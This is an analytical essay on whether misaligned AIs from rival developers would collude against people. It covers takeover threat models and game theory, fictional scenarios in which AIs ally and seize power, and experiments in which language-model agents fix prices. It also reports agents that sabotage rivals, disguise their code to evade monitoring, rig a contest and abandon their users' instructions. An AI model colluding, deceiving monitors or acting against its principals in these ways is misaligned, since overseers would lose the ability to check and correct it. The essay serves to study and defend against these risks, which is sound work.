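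These agents meet repeatedly too, as buyers and sellers or as writers and reviewers of code. Some forget everything once a task ends, but others have a lasting memory or can leave notes in a shared file. They may also meet in several places at once, which makes cheating easier to punish. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two companies that are the only competitors in one market and face a third company in another. Because each of the two can punish the other in both markets, they can sustain collusion in both with a patience of 0.60, although a cartel of three would normally need 0.67.

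Common knowledge is probably the hardest of Drexler's conditions to judge. An agent can't easily tell whether another company's agent is misaligned, or whether an invitation to join a plot is a test by its own developer. That uncertainty should make a cautious agent slow to reply. However, models can read news stories and companies' safety reports that describe how particular models have misbehaved.

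A designer could make collusion harder by hiding agents' identities from one another, showing each agent a different part of the information, delaying news of what the others did, and regularly replacing some agents. Idowu and colleagues list some of these measures. All of them are easier with one organisation in charge. If different companies control the agents, each company may lack the access it needs to monitor the whole group.

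Companies may not want to stop every kind of collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that AIs can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers didn't intend it. A shop whose pricing agent has learned to keep prices high by colluding has little reason to stop it.

Large customers can create some of Drexler's conditions. A bank could buy code from one developer's AI and have AIs from three other developers review it. The reviewers couldn't message one another, and any objection would block the code. The bank couldn't do this if there were only one developer, so competition helps here, but only because the bank uses some developers' AIs to check another's work.

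### How many AIs a plot needs

The bank can let one objection stop a piece of code, but nobody can make a takeover depend on every developer's AIs joining in. An AI that stays out matters only if it can stop the others or expose them. Suppose three developers' AIs run a country's power grid, telephone network and banks, while two other developers' AIs mostly write advertisements and help with homework. The first group may have no need for the second, and no reason to tell it anything.

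Having more providers can make a plot more likely to find enough willing AIs, if it needs only some of the providers' AIs. Suppose there are five providers, and each one's AIs have an independent 50% chance of being willing to join. If the plot needs all five, the chance that all are willing is only 3%. If it needs any three, the chance that enough are willing is 50%, the same as for a single provider whose AIs could take over alone. If it needs any two, the chance is 81%.

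The AIs still have to find out which of the others are willing to join. If they have to approach all five groups to find three, all five know about the plot, and the chance of exposure in the first month is 41% on the earlier assumptions. If they guess correctly which three to approach, the chance is 27%. The real difference could be larger, because a group that refuses is probably more likely to report the plot than one that accepts.

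A commenter in an online discussion of Drexler's argument made the related objection that dictators often purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a larger circle has a better chance of gathering enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both seem right, since a larger group contains more possible recruits and more possible informers. The recruits matter more than the informers if the plot needs only a few members, but less if it needs nearly everyone.

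An AI that stays out of the plot can also do more against some kinds of attack than others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that secretly prepares a highly contagious and lethal virus and then releases it. Even willing AIs might be unable to protect people from that. They would have a better chance of stopping a plot that had to take over power stations one by one.

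Another participant in the online discussions took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. They were convinced that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thought this would take careful design and a large group of AIs. They expected collusion to become almost certain as AIs grew more intelligent if there were only two of them with few restrictions, as when two AIs debate in front of a judge. They also liked designs in which an AI's lies can do little harm. For instance, an AI might suggest where an ordinary program should look for a solution, while the program checks every step itself. Bad advice would then waste time but could not produce a wrong answer.

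If that is right, today's market is close to the two-AI case. It has only a few leading developers, their agents can communicate fairly freely, and nobody is in charge of its design. A sixth or seventh developer might help a little, but customers and governments would probably help more by having rival AIs check one another's work and strictly limiting what those AIs can say to each other.

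## Whether AIs with different goals would ally against people

Having one developer's AI check another's work helps only if the checker has some reason to side with people. Misaligned AIs from different developers might have very different goals, so people might be able to play them off against one another. Most participants in this debate accept that the AIs could be rivals, but they disagree about whether rivals would still join forces until people were no longer an obstacle.

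### Yudkowsky against Drexler

In 2022 Drexler restated the case against inevitable collusion in an online post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI takeover, replied underneath it. Yudkowsky imagined 20 systems, all much smarter than people, in a situation that people had set up to make them betray one another. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Each system cares how the future turns out.
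2. All 20 get a better outcome if they cooperate than if they all betray one another.
3. Each can estimate how likely the others are to cooperate, and will cooperate if that likelihood is high enough.
4. People can't design a situation that stops much smarter systems from working this out.

Drexler disputed the first step, which Yudkowsky took for granted. As in *Reframing Superintelligence*, he objected to treating a highly capable system as a mind with goals of its own. His example this time was the language model, which learns to predict text and can imitate a person with goals without having goals itself. A deal can't benefit a system that has no stake in the future, so the other three steps don't apply to it.

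Drexler also objected that people had dismissed promising safety methods on the grounds that very capable AIs would always collude. He thought such a sweeping conclusion needed something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He thought some possible sets of 20 superintelligences would surely contain a traitor, but that the harder question was which kinds of system people could produce with today's training methods.

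The two came closer to agreeing about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that people might stop fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs would protect the world from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler repeated his hope that AIs limited to specific tasks would help people build strong defences first, and added that the defenders could start with far more resources. Yudkowsky also thought it was dangerous to have AIs spy on one another, because they would spend their time thinking about minds and deception. He preferred a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds.

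Drexler's objection is strong for a system that answers one question and then starts afresh. It is weaker for today's agents, but Yudkowsky's argument works only if they have goals beyond their current task, and it is unclear whether they do.

### When a joint takeover pays

Readers of Drexler's post went on to argue about a simple example. Two AIs have unrelated goals, and each assigns a value of 1 to controlling the world itself and 0 to any other outcome. If they do nothing, people will shut both down. If they act together, they defeat people and toss a coin for control. Acting together is worth 0.5 to each AI and shutdown is worth 0, so both join in, although each has an even chance of ending up with nothing.

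Hostility between AIs with different goals stops them from allying against people only if it is extreme, for example if each AI considers the other's victory as bad as its own would be good.

| Outcome | Value to an AI that cares only about its own control | Value to an AI that counts its rival's win as an equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| It wins control | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival wins control | 0 | −1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 |
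| Coin toss between the two AIs | 0.5 | 0 |

An AI whose goals are exactly opposed to its rival's gains nothing from an alliance that gives each an even chance of winning, so the slightest drawback or risk deters it. Two AIs that merely want different things are far from exact opposites. Suppose an AI values its own victory at 1 and continued human control at 0. If it minds its rival's victory only 90% as much as it values its own, the alliance is worth 0.05 to it, and it joins.

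Yudkowsky granted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thought that building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has. One critic replied that reversing a goal is easy because mathematically it is only a change of sign. That would help only if people could first find the goal inside the model. Giving two AIs opposing jobs is not enough either, because a misaligned AI assigned to find faults may not care whether it finds any.

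The same critic had a better objection, which was that the example assumes people are the common enemy from the start. If people and two AIs all want control, one AI might as easily ally with people against the other. To see which alliance an AI would choose, one has to compare what each side can offer it. An AI does better by joining a plot than by reporting it if

p × s > r,

where p is the chance that the plot succeeds, s is the AI's share of the winnings and r is the value of what people can credibly offer it for reporting. All values are fractions of what full control would be worth to the AI.

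If a plot has a 60% chance of success and an AI would get a half share, the plot is worth 0.30 to that AI. The AI joins the plot if people offer something worth 0.20 and reports it if they offer 0.35. Adding a third equal partner cuts each share from a half to a third, so the chance of success would have to rise from 60% to 90% for the plot to be worth as much to each AI as before.

How much people would have to offer an AI to report the plot depends on how much it can use. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, people would have to offer 30% of the world's resources to match a 60% chance of getting half. But if it could get all it wants from 1%, half would be worth no more to it than 1%. It would then prefer a guaranteed 1% to a 60% chance of half, and would report the plot for a reward that people could easily give. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to what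 training produces.

### Why neither side can easily promise

The calculation changes if the AI doubts it will get what it was promised. Suppose people offer the AI a reward worth 0.35 if they deliver it. The table shows how doubts about people and about allies affect its choice.

| Chance that allies keep the deal | Chance that people pay | Value of the plot | Value of reporting | Better choice |
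|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.35 | Report |
| 100% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.175 | Join |
| 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.175 | Report |
| 50% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.0875 | Join |

People would have trouble using the promise of a reward to persuade an AI to warn them of a takeover. AIs have no legal rights, so an AI can't sue if the reward never arrives. A new government or a company's new owners may not feel bound by an old promise, and once the danger has passed, people no longer need the AI that warned them. To claim the reward, the AI may also have to reveal what it really wants, which could prompt its developer to retrain it.

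The AIs have a similar problem with one another. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which two misaligned AIs become allies. According to its commentary, the best policy for each is to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". Their alliance holds at first only because neither could win alone. AI capabilities can change within months, so an AI that accepts an even split today risks its partner becoming strong enough to take everything next year.

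If AIs could make binding deals with one another but not with people, AIs plotting against people would have a large advantage. Three ways for AIs to make such deals with one another come up repeatedly: predicting what the other AI will do, reading its code, and building a successor that enforces the deal.

### Predicting each other

Suppose two AIs have to decide separately whether to keep quiet about a plot. Each does better by reporting it, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both report. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and standard game theory predicts that both will report.

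Logical decision theory gives a different answer in some cases. It holds that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its reasoning will conclude wherever that reasoning runs. Two exact copies in the same position will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both report or both keep quiet, and they prefer that both keep quiet.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, has described how this might extend to AIs that are not copies. Bad reasoners go wrong in many different ways, so reasoners should become more alike as they improve. A very capable AI could then predict the others by looking at its own conclusions. If it considered pretending to cooperate and cheating later, it would have to expect the others to consider the same plan, which would leave them all worse off. So it would cooperate sincerely, and the AIs would conspire without exchanging a message. People would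 be left out because they can't follow the AIs' reasoning well enough to take part, which is much the same reason Yudkowsky gives for excluding them.

The AIs' reasoning doesn't have to match perfectly for keeping quiet to be the better choice. Suppose an AI gets 5 if it alone reports, 3 if both keep quiet, 1 if both report, and 0 if it keeps quiet while the other reports. If c is the chance that the other AI makes the same choice, keeping quiet is worth 3c on average and reporting is worth c + 5(1 − c). Keeping quiet is better if c is above 5/7, or about 71%. If people raise the reward for reporting alone from 5 to 10, c has to be above about 83%.

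One objection is that an AI can be good at predicting the world without following any particular decision theory. Training might produce AIs that treat even their own copies as strangers, though nobody knows how to ensure that. Rival AIs may also be in very different positions. An AI that is about to fall behind has more reason to gamble than the leader does, so the two may choose differently even if they reason in the same way.

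Similar reasoning can also lead to betrayal. If two players each follow the rule "share with the other if the other would share with me", they could consistently both share or both refuse. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that reasoning through the rule doesn't settle which will happen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar outcome in practice, among agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

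### Reading each other's code

If an AI could read another AI's program, it could check what the other will do instead of guessing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's program before it moves.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. An opponent can't exploit it, because it never cooperates without proof that the opponent will too. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the search is long enough, which is surprising because each cooperates only if it can prove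 that the other will.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that had only partial information. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation stood for collusion, the programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about one another. Cooperation also became more common in an evolutionary simulation where more successful programs spread.

The main difficulty is that these programs are tiny compared with a modern AI, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to prove much about. Glass thinks formally checking a program written by an adversary is hopeless in practice. In a 2013 tournament where entrants' programs could read one another's code, the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

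Glass's own game replaces code with plain English. Each strategy is a short document, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides whether the first player shares some money or takes it all. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. The one that always took came last of nine, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. However, the document a player shows is also the rule Claude applies, so a player can't promise one thing and do another, whereas a misaligned AI could describe itself as a loyal partner and then behave differently.

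Language models can at least play the simpler games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models write short Python programs that could read their opponents' programs, and some of the programs adapted to what they read. But a model that can analyse a page of Python may be unable to work out another model's goals from its weights, the numbers set during training.

AIs at rival companies would also struggle to obtain each other's weights, since companies guard these closely. Even if an AI sent its weights to a potential partner, the partner would have to check that they belonged to the model actually running. An open-weight model is easier to study, but it can't inspect a closed model in return. Duclaux and colleagues note that, in practice, agents may only be able to question one another, or may know little more than that they come from the same company or model family. Copies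 at one company would therefore start with an advantage. If deals depend on inspection, competition between developers probably makes them slower to arrange.

### Building a successor to enforce the deal

Two AIs could also hand everything over to a new AI that they design to carry out their agreement. This happens in one ending of AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast. An American company's AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, have different misaligned goals but agree in 2028 to support each other against people. Each gains factories and military power by telling its own government that the other country is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the AIs propose peace, and both countries replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. It pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals while people believe it serves both countries, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

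The scheme doesn't need much trust because both sides make the replacement gradually while each watches the other. Betrayal becomes less attractive as the replacement goes on. An AI that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own country's machines, as well as all of the other side's. Hiding some computers would also be risky, since the new AI would look for them.

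But the scheme offers little protection at first. When 1% of the machines have changed over, an AI that breaks the deal loses control of only that 1%. The AIs must also know how to give a successor exactly the goals they agreed on, which AI 2027 treats as impossible today. Each would have to check that the other had not hidden a preference in the design, which could be as hard as reading an AI's goals from its weights.

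People would also have to accept the replacement, which takes time. The AI Futures Project's later scenario also includes a Consensus-1, and its AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only that system. Meanwhile, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the computing power used for AI. An alliance that depended on a joint successor would therefore take a long time to coordinate, and people would have some chance to find out what they were really installing.

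That scenario also goes better for people, partly because there are more companies. At the start, three American developers are within a month of one another. One of them builds Agent-4, a misaligned AI that lets Chinese hackers steal it and quickly joins forces with the leading Chinese AI. The two merge their operations so closely that neither can easily leave. But another American company's AI is on people's side and has far more computing power, and the two allied AIs estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They settle for three-quarters of outer space, and people keep the Earth and the remaining quarter.

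Both stories show how a deal might work, but they are poor evidence that one would happen. The idea of Consensus-1 in the second story comes from the first, so the two don't support it independently. They also differ on the point that matters most for competition, whether the AI faces a strong opponent on people's side. Agent-5 has no such opponent, whereas Agent-4 has one because a rival company happened to solve the alignment problem.

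### Who gets to negotiate

Ruthenis finds prediction and code inspection plausible but thinks AIs could ally without either. On this view, the AIs would have the advantage simply because they could communicate with one another faster and in more detail than with people.

Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other, so the tribe secretly offers to help one of them set a trap for the other. The offer is sensible, and the nation considers it. But before it meets the tribe again, its representatives meet the other nation's many times to discuss borders and trade. The secret gets out, the other nation makes a better offer, and the two divide the land between them. The tribe lost because it was absent when the nations bargained, not because they had become friends.

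The same could happen if AIs exchanged thousands of messages while an official read one report. They might also hide proposals in ordinary text, where only another very capable AI would notice them. But the argument is weaker if people control the channels. People also have an advantage the tribe lacked, because a developer can save a copy of its AI and run it repeatedly with different offers and questions. Drexler suggested having other AIs do this kind of probing to make deception risky. It would be much harder to do with another company's AI.

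The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar argument from history in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He expects that AIs could overpower people while competing fiercely among themselves, and cites three conquerors who succeeded despite infighting. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against his superiors' orders, and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and ended up fighting other Spaniards during the conquest. The Portuguese commander Afonso captured the port of Malacca against a rival's wishes.

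Some readers objected that disease explains the American conquests better than skill or cooperation does. Smallpox and other diseases killed a huge part of the population and threw the governments into chaos. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat about times of disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's victories in the Indian Ocean did not depend on plague, which gives Kokotajlo's view some support.

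The example is less clear about alliances. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Since most of the winning side was local, a closer parallel would be some AIs and many people against everyone else. Kokotajlo himself suggests that a takeover might start as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies, and people who sided with the AIs would also fare badly if the AIs did the same.

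Cortés's story also gives some support to the claim that rivalry causes delay. He had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage when he had to leave the capital to fight the other Spaniards. By the time he returned, a revolt was under way. His men fled with heavy losses and did not begin the final assault until the following year. Spanish rivalry may well have delayed the city's fall by months, but it did not prevent it.

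### AIs that would rather keep things as they are

Some people expect AIs to have interests as varied as people's and to cooperate only when it suits them, so they think it is a mistake to divide the world into AIs and people. If they are right, an attempt to seize power would threaten the plans of most other AIs as well as those of people. An AI that already has computers and customers might not want to risk them for a share in a takeover that could fail.

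An AI with modest aims could plausibly defend the present arrangement. A misaligned AI with large ambitions has less reason to do so, because people may soon retrain it or replace it with a newer model. It would be weighing a risky plot against probable replacement. It might still help people stop someone else's plot if it expected to be one of the victims.

A more hopeful possibility is that AIs with partly human-friendly goals would compromise on something close to what people want. If one AI wanted to remove all pleasure from human life and another wanted to increase it, they could agree to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone. With many such AIs, the errors in their goals might largely cancel out, but only if they don't all have the same errors. Even then, people might survive without staying in charge.

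More developers make it more likely that at least one builds an AI that sides with people. If each has an independent 30% chance of doing so, having four developers instead of one raises the chance from 30% to 76%. But with four developers, the chance that at least one AI doesn't side with people is 99%. The AI Futures Project considers the overall effect uncertain. An aligned AI has people's support and can tell the truth about itself, while a misaligned one can break laws and act without permission.

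A growing number of rivals may also push an AI to act early. Imagine an AI that has a 10% chance of overpowering people today and would have a 20% chance next year. If it succeeds, it then has to beat every other AI, and all of them are equally strong. If there are two AIs today, including this one, its chance of ending up in control is 5%. If there will be five next year, waiting cuts that to 4%, so it does better by acting now. If there will be only three, waiting raises it to almost 7%. Rivalry could therefore bring some attempts forward. These early attempts would probably fail more often, and each failure would warn people about the next.

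### An experiment with incompatible goals

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested what some current models do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of the same model, each on its own computer, had access to a fourth computer that ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up in use. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model and watched each run for up to four hours.

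The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. Some disguised their own software as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its program report that it was written in a rival's language so the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

Nevertheless, 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, which Anthropic counted only if all three agents agreed to settle. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. In some Mythos runs, an agent won by force and then undid its victory to negotiate. So agents that start with incompatible goals can attack one another and still reach an agreement within hours.

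This supports Yudkowsky's view only slightly more than the view that different goals would stop AIs from allying. All the agents in a run were copies of one model, which should make it easier for them to understand and predict one another. Their goals were also temporary instructions, and an agent may give up an instruction far more readily than something it cares about. Many of the truces would also have been useless for plotting against people, because the agents apologised in notes that people could read, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

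A few of the Mythos 5 agreements look more worrying. In one, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the agent working in Rust suggested tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that suited it. The Rust agent won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions under rules the agents had negotiated among themselves.

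## Experiments on collusion between models from different developers

The agents that reached truces in Anthropic's experiment were all copies of one model, so the experiment didn't test whether models from rival developers would reach truces as easily. Economists have come closer to testing this. Since late 2023, they have put language models in charge of competing firms to see whether prices stay high, and some newer studies mix models from different companies.

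### The pricing game

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) adapted a game that economists had already used to test simpler pricing programs. Each AI agent sets the price of one firm's product. In each round, the agents choose their prices at the same time, and each then sees all the prices and its own sales and profit. Each agent is told to maximize its long-run profit. The instructions don't mention collusion, and the agents can't exchange messages. The agents aren't told how sales depend on price, so each has to learn this from a record of earlier rounds and short notes it writes to itself.

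Each unit costs $1 to make. A buyer picks one of the products or buys nothing, and cheaper products attract more buyers. With four sellers, the share of buyers who choose the first seller is

w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 1), where w = e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25).

The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. If a seller raises its price by 25 cents, its w falls by a factor of about 2.7, so small price differences move a lot of customers.

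The two benchmarks are the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which one owner of all the products would charge. With four sellers, each earns about 0.08 per potential buyer at the competitive price of $1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of $2.05. If three sellers stay at $2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to $1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each. These payoffs give the patience threshold of 0.54 from the earlier cartel example.

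The collusion index measures how far profits have moved from one benchmark to the other:

index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit of 0.08 on average and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit of 0.20. If they earn 0.14, the index is (0.14 − 0.08) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.5. A price war can make the index negative, but so can prices so high that most buyers stay away, so interpreting a negative index requires looking at the prices too.

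Fish and colleagues first had two GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. The agents priced above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, and one set brought profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79 and the index works out at about 0.43.

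The agents occasionally warned in their notes against starting a price war. To check whether the notes affected prices, the researchers reset the game to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose prices again. The agent then set much higher prices. So the agents seem to keep prices high partly because they expect others to retaliate, which is also how economists explain human cartels.

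### Changing one thing at a time

Keppo and colleagues looked for differences between sellers that would break this pattern. Most of their agents ran a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. They counted prices as settled once the prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
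|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 195 |
| Two agents that care only about the current round | 0% | 159 |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about the current round | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient agents, one of which can't see the other's prices | 7% | 151 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model | 21% | 458 |
| A language model and a trial-and-error program that keeps learning | 8% | Never |
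| A language model and a trial-and-error program that has stopped learning | 2% | Never |

Prices rose less than half as much when one agent was patient and the other impatient. In a typical run, the impatient agent kept its price around $1.60, and the patient one stayed a few cents above it instead of starting a price war. This effect may require extreme impatience. Keppo and colleagues told the impatient agent to give future profit no weight, whereas prices hardly changed when Fish and colleagues merely told both agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit.

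Unequal access to data disrupted collusion more. An agent that couldn't see its rival's prices couldn't detect when the rival raised them to invite a matching increase, so it didn't change its own price. The rival got no response and then undercut it.

Unequal model size had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed. But this took more than twice as long as with two models of equal size.

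The trial-and-error programs were the language model's most disruptive partners. Each program records which price has been most profitable after each combination of recent prices, which makes its own price jump around. The programs kept undercutting the language model as it attempted to hold a stable price.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient agents and report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, although the competitive price falls with more sellers. The correct competitive price for each market can be calculated from the demand formula.

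| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise over $1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Rise over that price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | $1.92 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | $2.05 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | $2.10 |

Three agents charged $2.00, exactly the monopoly price, though they may have settled there because it is a round number. Five agents never settled on a price, but their lowest price in the last round was still about 15% above the competitive level. Adding sellers beyond the third weakened collusion, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

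A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had results in the same direction, but with much higher prices. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. The average fell to $2.00 when the agents were unequally patient and to $2.09 when they had unequal data, but both were still above the monopoly price.

### Four developers in one market

None of those tests mixed models from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) of Pusan National University in South Korea mixed them in markets with four sellers each. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. All ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

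Lee tested 11 kinds of market. In four, a single model ran every firm. In six, two models ran two firms each, and in the last, each of the four models ran one firm. Lee ran each kind 20 times for 200 rounds and calculated the index from the last 50 rounds. The third column below gives the index that would result if mixing models just averaged their single-model results.

| Market | Index | Average of the single-model markets | Average price | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
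|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | $1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | $2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | $1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | $2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | $1.55 | 3 |
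| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | $1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | $1.41 | 5 |

In GPT's own market, its prices drifted far above the monopoly level in 14 of the 20 runs, and many buyers bought nothing. Its negative score there therefore doesn't mean that it competed hard.

Mixing models did not by itself clearly reduce collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The most collusive market of all paired Google's model with Anthropic's. The market with all four models had an index of 0.02, far below the single-model average. That difference is probably real, although it is still significant on only one of Lee's two statistical tests after correction for the number of comparisons.

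The four-model result is weak support for the claim that rivalry makes coordination harder, because that market included a GPT seller, and prices were less stable in every market with GPT. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Two of the two-developer markets had a lower index than the market with all four. Without GPT, mixing slightly raised collusion, from an average of 0.58 in the single-model markets for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to 0.66 in the three pairs made from them. A market with one seller for each of those three would have helped to separate the effect of the number of developers from that of GPT, but Lee didn't run one.

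Each model's opening price and when it stopped changing its price mattered more. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50, regardless of their rivals. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly kept theirs the same. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher. Prices in markets with Claude and DeepSeek started lower, and DeepSeek's frequent cuts pulled them down further before Claude stopped responding.

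Gemini's high opening price helped Claude and DeepSeek more than it helped Gemini. When Gemini and DeepSeek firms shared a market, the Gemini firms charged $1.85 and the DeepSeek firms charged $1.79. This lower price gave the DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. After the opening rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time.

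This is hard to reconcile with the textbook cartel, in which members keep prices high because they fear punishment. Some of what Lee measured may be inertia, since agents that stop adjusting their prices can keep them high without having coordinated. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices settled at their opening level of $3.00. The agents earned less than half the competitive profit at that price, but their notes described the outcome as stable cooperation.

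### A game about quantities

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested cross-developer pairs in a different game. Two firms make the same two products and choose how much of each to produce, and the total produced determines the price. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each firm makes mostly one product and faces little competition for it. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe) by comparing it with the outcome expected under ordinary competition.

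The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of the same model had an average score of 2.98, and pairs of different models averaged 3.22. GPT-5 Mini with Gemini scored highest, at 3.60. Pairing models from different developers therefore didn't disrupt collusion here either, though the set-up may have made dividing the market unusually easy. The game follows an earlier one in which each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, which gave the firms an obvious way to split the market without discussing it.

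Telling the agents not to collude made little difference. The average score over all six pairings fell from 3.10 to 3.02, and the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini agents in the pricing game to avoid collusion, prices fell almost to cost. This may be because an agent that sets prices can see that obeying means charging less, whereas one that concentrates on the products it makes cheaply may think it is just running a sensible business.

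Penalties worked much better. A separate program watched the public sales figures and fined firms that appeared to be dividing the market, taking 35% of a round's profit at first and up to all of it for repeat offences. The average score fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to about 6%. The rule behind the design is that collusion stops paying if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

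Agents don't have to disapprove of collusion for this to work. It held for pairs from different developers as well as for copies.

### When the agents can talk

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. These agents colluded in larger groups than Keppo and colleagues' agents did, perhaps because they could talk or because they ran stronger models.

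In Vending-Bench Arena, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, models from different developers each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email, trade with and pay one another. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed there against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. According to Inc., it recruited one rival by saying it was already working with the seller run by GPT-5.2.

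OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition. TechFeed reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which model they were dealing with. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents started coordinating prices once they learned that their vending machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

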